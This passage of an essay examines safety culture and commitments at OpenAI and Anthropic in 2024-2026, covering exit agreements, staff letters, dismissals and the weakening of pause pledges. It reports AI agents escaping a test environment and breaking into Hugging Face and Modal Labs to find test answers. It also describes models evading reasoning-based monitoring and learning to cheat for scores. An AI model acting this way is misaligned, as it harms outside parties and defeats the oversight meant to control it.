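The turnover continued, and Gizmodo remarked on how often OpenAI lost its heads of safety. Early in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company broke up a team of seven that promoted its mission, and moved the members to other teams. That August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson told TNW that research leaders on cyberattacks, biology and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Spreading safety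 work across a company may bring it closer to the people who build the models, but it can also leave nobody with the time or standing to object to a launch.

### What it cost to criticise the company

Technology workers often receive much of their pay in shares that gradually vest, or become theirs. Someone who leaves normally keeps the vested shares as pay already earned. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI was using vested shares to keep former staff quiet.

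The exit papers banned departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper said was probably worth millions of dollars. In two cases she reviewed, employees had seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

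Altman responded within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should never have existed, that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

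Piper's second report cast doubt on these explanations. Kwon had signed a letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to release the company from legal claims or lose vested shares. Business Insider reports that on 10 April 2023 Altman signed the founding papers of the company that held the staff's equity. It also quotes an employment lawyer who called the threat "egregious and unusual". Chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the threat, but it does show that he approved the arrangement.

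OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and said it would release former staff from earlier promises not to criticise it.

Nobody has shown that anyone lost shares under these agreements, but the threat of losing them could still keep people quiet. Those who signed also could not reveal that they had agreed not to criticize the company. If a safety researcher left OpenAI and said nothing, neither outsiders nor former colleagues deciding whether to stay could tell whether she had no complaints or had signed. Rotblat's colleagues likewise did not know why he left in 1944, because he had been forbidden to tell them.

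The agreements also put the most pressure on the people who knew most. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for years had the most shares to lose and the best information about its safety record.

### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little duty to share it, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Laws that protect whistleblowers were not enough, they argued, because these mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

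1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Current and former staff must have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company must support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
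4. The company may not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand is the most contentious. A company has good reason to worry if each employee may decide when its processes have failed, and some of its secrets could help a rival or a criminal. The signers accepted part of this objection, agreeing that staff should first use a company's anonymous process once a good one existed, and should never release more confidential information than necessary. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains that the principles should let people deal with concerns without having to trust the company alone to handle them.

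Newton was sympathetic but had begun to find warnings about AI tedious, because the harms so far had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". He wrote this two years before OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers.

Eleven of the thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all withheld their names. The only person to sign openly while employed at a frontier lab was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Seven months earlier, 747 OpenAI employees had been willing to tell their board that it was incompetent.

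This difference may be partly because many staff disagreed with the 2024 letter, or because its organisers asked few people to sign. But the risks of signing were also quite different. The 2023 letter supported the chief executive, several top executives signed it, and Microsoft had offered a job to anyone who needed one. The 2024 letter criticised management, and no large company had promised to hire everyone who signed it, so a signer whom OpenAI considered disloyal would have faced the consequences largely alone.

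### The dismissals of October 2026

By 2024 OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said the official reason for his firing was a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said the company told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not also written a memo criticising its security.

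A similar dispute followed two years later. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

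The company first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but the company did not say publicly what they were.

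The day before that statement, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they went beyond their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still developing its rules during an unprecedented investigation.

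Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models, which depends partly on people being able to read a model's written reasoning. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. She had been given access to help with recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, but they had not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

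All three deny leaking information for an article in The Information on 1 September, which reported that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They say the article harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also say that they had heard rumours about a shared memo for the board, but that OpenAI never raised the matter with them.

Both sides agree that Korbak communicated with METR, Balesni shared material outside the company, and Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether OpenAI had permitted what Korbak and Balesni did, and whether Wang's mistake deserved dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle either question without seeing the policies and the messages, which OpenAI may be unable to publish without exposing the information it says it wants to protect. The researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. The evidence does not establish Balesni's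 wider claim that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, or OpenAI's claim that its policies, which it has not shown, were clear.

Whoever is right about the policies, the dismissals may also have made other staff less willing to speak up. Korbak and colleagues write that until then they could disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that former colleagues are now afraid to do either. They argue that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. All three people making these claims have a grievance, and nobody has measured how many colleagues stopped speaking up. But they also credit OpenAI with an open culture before October, which makes it harder to read the letter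 as a general attack on the company.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its recent promise to give outside safety auditors access like that of employees, to stop work that would make models harder to monitor, and to write down how staff may deal with outside organisations. Clear written rules would help even if the company's account is correct, because they would let it punish real leaks without frightening people whose job is to talk to auditors.

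OpenAI's dismissals could have served a real need for secrecy and also removed people who had become inconvenient. Its models and methods are valuable, and a leak could help a less careful rival. But a confidentiality rule that covers nearly everything gives managers wide discretion over whom to punish. Most safety concerns at a frontier lab involve confidential facts, so a researcher can hardly describe a serious problem to an outsider without drawing on them.

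Losing access to OpenAI was probably a greater threat to these three than losing the salary. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped to found the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. People with such records can usually find another job, but they cannot easily regain access to OpenAI's unreleased models or to the executives who decide what to do with them. A researcher who joined mainly to influence those decisions may therefore keep quiet about a smaller problem so that she can object to a larger one later.

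The three were still loyal to OpenAI after it dismissed them. They called its mission central to their lives, urged their former colleagues to hold the company to it, and ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," the sentence staff had posted in support of Altman in 2023.

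## Anthropic: joining the race in order to make it safer

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought at least one of the companies building the most powerful AI should put safety first. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, had co-led the OpenAI team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several people from that effort joined him at Anthropic to build competing models. Five years later, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI much more capable than people.

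### The case for a careful company at the front

Anthropic argues that somebody will soon build very powerful AI even if one group of worried researchers stays out, and that people who worry less would then do the work. By building a leading company, the worried researchers can study the most capable models, which outsiders often can't access, and show that a safeguard is affordable by using it in a product that people pay for. Officials may also take their calls for strict rules more seriously than those of other critics, because the rules would bind their own company too.

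This argument asks for less than ordinary race logic does. Anthropic doesn't have to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in virtually every field. It only has to stay close enough to the leaders that rivals copy it and legislators listen. Even so, the argument depends on all of the following:

1. Rivals would build equally dangerous systems at about the same time without Anthropic.
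2. A place at the front allows safety research and influence that the same people could not have elsewhere.
3. These benefits outweigh the harm of adding another strong competitor, which speeds up the technology and puts pressure on everyone else.
4. The company stays more careful than its rivals, although it needs the same customers and investors.
5. The company can tell when its approach is failing, and would then stop.

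Anthropic can point to some success in setting norms. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also treats these policies as a foundation for the new laws. But the idea came partly from outside the company. Anthropic (2023) credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR, with the framework that inspired its policy. Still, rivals probably would not have copied the idea if a leading company had not adopted it first.

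It is much harder to tell whether such gains outweigh the extra speed, because nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic. OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution. OpenAI had also argued, in its Charter, that it must be at the cutting edge. Some of its staff then lost confidence in the company and founded Anthropic on much the same argument, which added another competitor to the race.

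### A promise to pause

Anthropic's best evidence that it would stop if necessary was the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 at level 2, because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its protections fell short of what a model's level required.

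Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. It wanted the tests to give warning with roughly a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's protections were not ready, the company would stop training it. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior managers would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

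The policy left Anthropic little room to justify taking risks by pointing to its competitors. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Ordinary commercial competition was not grounds for an exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

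Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. The commitment lasted almost two and a half years (Anthropic, 2026, lists the dates of each version).

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic promised about stopping |
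|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | To pause training or delay release whenever its protections fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | The same, with more flexible tests |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | To restrict release and further scaling if its protections were not ready |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | To delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same, while remaining free to pause whenever it sees fit |

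Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy before 2026. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, and it doubled the interval between tests to six months. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it first applied level 3 protections, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. But in that version of the policy, Anthropic still promised to hold back if it could not show that its protections were good enough.

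### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, which could make two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, happen in one. First, if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may go ahead if it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about their own models, it will delay until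 it can too. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

Anthropic explains that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The lack of clear results undermined a plan to use evidence of danger to persuade governments and other companies to act. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest protections alone, noting that RAND considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

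The company's main argument, though, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

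Anthropic deserves some credit for candour. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it always met them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Still, inconclusive tests and unattainable protections are poor reasons to give up a promise to pause, since the promise was meant for cases where the company could not show that a model was safe. Only the argument about rivals supports the change, and Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it wrote that their dangerous models were no excuse.

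Game theory offers a better defence of the revision than Kaplan did. In the original version of the two-lab example, a lab that always holds back gives its rival a reason to race. If the lab instead promises to do whatever its rival does, the rival gets 42 by racing and 66.5 by holding back, so the rival holds back. A promise to match others can therefore produce more restraint than a promise to hold back regardless. But this works only if each lab can see what the other is doing. Anthropic has several competitors, and a single careless one is enough to release it from its promise to match the rest. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

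Anthropic added checks on its own judgement. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because others pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. It must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Outsiders can then judge the reasoning, but they cannot stop the model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the same argument about rivals.

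Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused to drop its last limits on military use, although competitors were ready to replace it. It could evidently show restraint on its own, even when that put it at a disadvantage. Its executives could answer that the military limits left it free to keep building frontier models, whereas a long pause might not. That answer is reasonable, but it means that the company treats its place in the race as one it cannot give up alone, even for safety.

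### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two. He now wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and said both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

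Coxon tried to explain why people who think AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade keep building it. At OpenAI, he wrote, many staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic they understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. He insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and wrote that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

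If Coxon is right, the two groups avoid guilt in different ways. In Bandura's terms, people who have never absorbed the danger are disregarding the consequences, while those who have absorbed it and continue for humanity's sake rely on moral justification, which may or may not be sound. Anthropic's staff may have the better reason, but on Lepora and Goodin's account they also bear more responsibility if that reason proves wrong, because they know more about what they are contributing to. Coxon's comparison is one person's impression of many, but not all, colleagues, and he had worked at Anthropic for less than a year.

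The researcher who resigned considers Anthropic's safety work genuine, but thinks that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, says the researcher's complaint is that the safety work is inadequate to the pressure around it. The resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had been cutting back on safety, and much stronger evidence that someone inside could believe the company was sincere and still find its reasoning unacceptable.

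Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put his own estimate at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. He also called the risk from current models low. His estimate is a personal judgement, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk.

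Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks said companies keep building because of both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic officially cites only the competitors. Yet it was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and a long pause would have been difficult to explain to investors.

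In February, the company had argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate. Yet Nolan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently taken steps to pause training while they investigated cases in which their models took unauthorised actions during tests. These interruptions show that a company can stop for a while without immediately losing its place. But they were short and involved two companies with the same problem, so they don't show that one company could stop for a year and remain at the front.

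Stanciuc concludes that Hubinger's reply is evidence of a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone sees the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone. The rivals here are real, unlike the Soviet missiles of 1960. But the belief that no one else will act responsibly is hard to check, and staff at several companies can hold it about one another at the same time. In July, Amodei signed a call for a coordinated slowdown. Coxon thought that agreements between American companies to slow down had become more likely since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but he doubted that they would be enough to prevent a global race. He thought that preventing one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

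### Whether to take the job

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work at a frontier lab. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the foundation Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thought there was a double-digit chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined anyway because he thought the design of the models' character might matter a great deal. He believed a particular job can do good even if the company as a whole does harm, though he acknowledged that the ethics can get complicated.

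Joe Rogero, who writes about AI safety, says no to every software engineer who asks him whether to work at a frontier lab. He argues that the labs mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to control such machines. He thinks most of their safety work helps excuse further building without solving the hardest problems.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, takes a position between these two. In the original version of its review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, it wrote that many roles had a high potential to reduce risk. When it revised the review, now titled *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), in August 2024, it changed "many" to "some" because it had become more worried about the companies. It now recommends some safety, policy and security jobs and warns against work whose main effect is to speed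 up powerful AI. The review cites Anthropic's scaling policy as one example of a lab's good influence, but it was written before the policy lost its promise to pause.

These three positions depend partly on how easily a lab could replace the person. 80,000 Hours gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, since the labs' high pay suggests that good people are scarce. This strengthens the case for a gifted safety researcher to join and weakens it for a gifted pretraining researcher, because each would add something that a replacement might not. 80,000 Hours thinks larger models and more computing power are probably the biggest source of acceleration, so Coxon's old job was among the hardest to defend. Carlsmith's is easier to defend if he shapes the models' character better than the next candidate would.

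Rogero argues that people who take such jobs because they think they would be more careful than someone else must assume that they will not speed the lab up more than the average engineer would, that they will make it noticeably safer, and that they could do nothing better outside. He thinks the last assumption is wrong, because policy work needs technical people. Some of Carlsmith's readers similarly complained that he had overlooked the option of campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith would have to compare the good he could do inside the lab with the good he could do outside it, and not only with the good his replacement would do.

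The main reason to accept the risk of speeding up a lab is the chance to influence it from inside. Rogero grants that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done landmark safety research, including much of the world's work on understanding what goes on inside models. But he points out that labs also use safety research to improve their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, helped make models easier to control, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts this example but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. Nobody has measured the net effect, which probably differs from project to project.

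He is more convincing about changing what a company does. Junior staff rarely see the most sensitive information, and they may lose access to it after raising the alarm once. Many of OpenAI's safety staff tried to steer the company and then left. 80,000 Hours also advises against joining a company mainly to change its decisions. At Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks can at least speak openly, and the company promises not to use exit agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Their warnings informed the public, but neither man announced a change in the company's plans.

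Still, Rogero's advice never to join the labs would leave outside safety groups with fewer contacts inside them. He recommends working for METR, among others, but METR's investigation of OpenAI depended on an insider, Tomek Korbak. The labs might slow down for lack of staff if every cautious engineer followed Rogero's advice, but if only the most cautious did, the labs would keep going with fewer people willing to help an investigator. Rogero doubts that one more safety researcher would change much, but he does not show that losing hundreds would be harmless.

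The hardest danger for a lab's employees to assess is drift in their own judgement. Rogero thinks that pressure to advance the technology can distort everything they think and say. 80,000 Hours considers a complete change of view about the risks unlikely but warns that colleagues can gradually make people take them less seriously, and that high pay can keep people in a job after they think they should leave. It adds that colleagues may change someone's mind with good arguments. One of Carlsmith's readers worried that many researchers who fear AI reach similar justifications for joining the companies they fear. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when the people who agree all stand to gain from the conclusion.

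Hubinger's reply suggests that working at Anthropic has not made him complacent about AI. But a person can see the danger accurately and still come to overestimate how much her presence reduces it. That belief is harder to test than her view of the danger, and more comfortable to hold, because without it she would have to consider resigning. 80,000 Hours tells readers to reassess their role repeatedly and to be willing to leave if it proves harmful. A researcher could make this easier by writing down, before she starts, what would make her leave. Anthropic did something similar in 2023 when it wrote down what would make it stop, but it changed the rule before it had to follow it.

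## The 2026 staff call to slow AI: asking for a brake while still racing

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help make it possible to slow AI down. They kept working and did not ask their employers to slow down. Some of the executives who signed wrote that autumn about how the whole industry might go slower, while their companies kept competing.

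### What they signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government, in a single sentence, to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to this, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

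The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) put the number at 1,273 two days later, and it later passed 1,300. The signers included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

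A tool for slowing AI might be a way to check how much computing power each company is using, or an agreed procedure for deciding when to stop. The signers wanted the option to slow AI but did not say when anyone should use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI supported the statement as a company, but expected the need to pace AI to arrive "at some point in the future".

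There is a good case for asking only for the tools to slow AI. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if companies and governments don't lay the groundwork early, they will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. Two labs can match each other's restraint only if each can see what the other is doing, and at present they mostly can't. But someone can sign such a request and go on racing with a clear conscience, because it leaves the next step to the government. People who wanted an immediate slowdown and people who hoped never to need one could both sign it.

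Signing was also much safer than signing the open letter of 2024, which all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. This time OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, and Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Management's support probably brought in many signatures, but it probably also kept the request mild, since a company was unlikely to help draft a demand that it stop. Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called the race "deadly" and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

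### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses

On 21 July, a week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. It had been testing the cybersecurity skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in a sealed environment. The agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems and look for the answers to the test. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

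Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The damage was small, but people in the industry were alarmed that nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Pachocki later pointed out that the agents had respected one boundary by not trying to trick people, but had ignored others that followed from the spirit of their training. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

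By the end of July, Altman had said that the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published on 9 September, must therefore be wrong to place the breach in August. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes a passage from a 30 November essay in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a September pause in both the training and the evaluation of the company's top models, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". So OpenAI seems to have paused twice, unless Altman and Brockman misdated the first pause.

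OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It had never meant to release that model, and it released a stronger one, GPT-6 Astra, to the public on 3 September. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to do more work on security. A lab can end pauses like these once it has dealt with a specific problem, but a general slowdown is harder because there is no single problem to fix and so no obvious moment to resume.

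OpenAI had already pledged in its safety policy to stop development at a "critical" level of danger until it had better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the breach might have reached that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, as it does with the Charter's promise to help a careful rival.

### What the proposals would bind anyone to do

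On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*, the frankest call for restraint by a senior figure at OpenAI. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI's main way of catching bad behaviour is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. He reported that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until governments or auditors could enforce shared safety standards.

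In the same essay he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He did not think the field as a whole should speed up. He is in the position of a lab in the two-lab example, and his reasoning is consistent, but OpenAI is still doing what he fears. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that on the same day the company announced that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

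Six days later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis welcomed the plan. But White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, also reports that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its newest Mythos model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

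Critics doubted that the companies would accept rules that hurt them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to go slower. Anthropic may well be sincere, but it would benefit from a slowdown that kept the companies in their present order. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits. Pachocki's essay had named outside auditors as one way to enforce the standards he wanted.

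President Trump and six AI companies then signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

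On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. The sources were anonymous and may have been more worried than the average employee, so the report does not establish how common these views are.

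One option under debate was to keep the best models internal. That would protect the public from misuse but do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. The prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was an internal model. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

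Two days before Mills's report, OpenAI had made the most specific proposal so far. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should use a common measure of progress to set shared safety standards. The measure applies to a model after pretraining but before later training. The model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a text, and its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of 2.7, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments. When the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, models began to solve open mathematical problems.

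Under the proposal, labs would set limits on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Loss is an attractive measure because it falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so a lab could tell when it was approaching a limit.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A lab that had reached its loss limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement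 learning, which Kaplan warned might be more dangerous. Mills's sources blamed the same method for teaching models to cheat for higher scores. Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company is not comparable to 0.76 at another.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing numbers that help its competitors and agreed that perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several. The two OpenAI essays of November did not name anyone outside the companies to check the scores, whereas Kaplan did bring in outside evaluators.

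| Date in 2026 | Proposal | What it bound anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Staff ask for tools to pace AI | Nothing |
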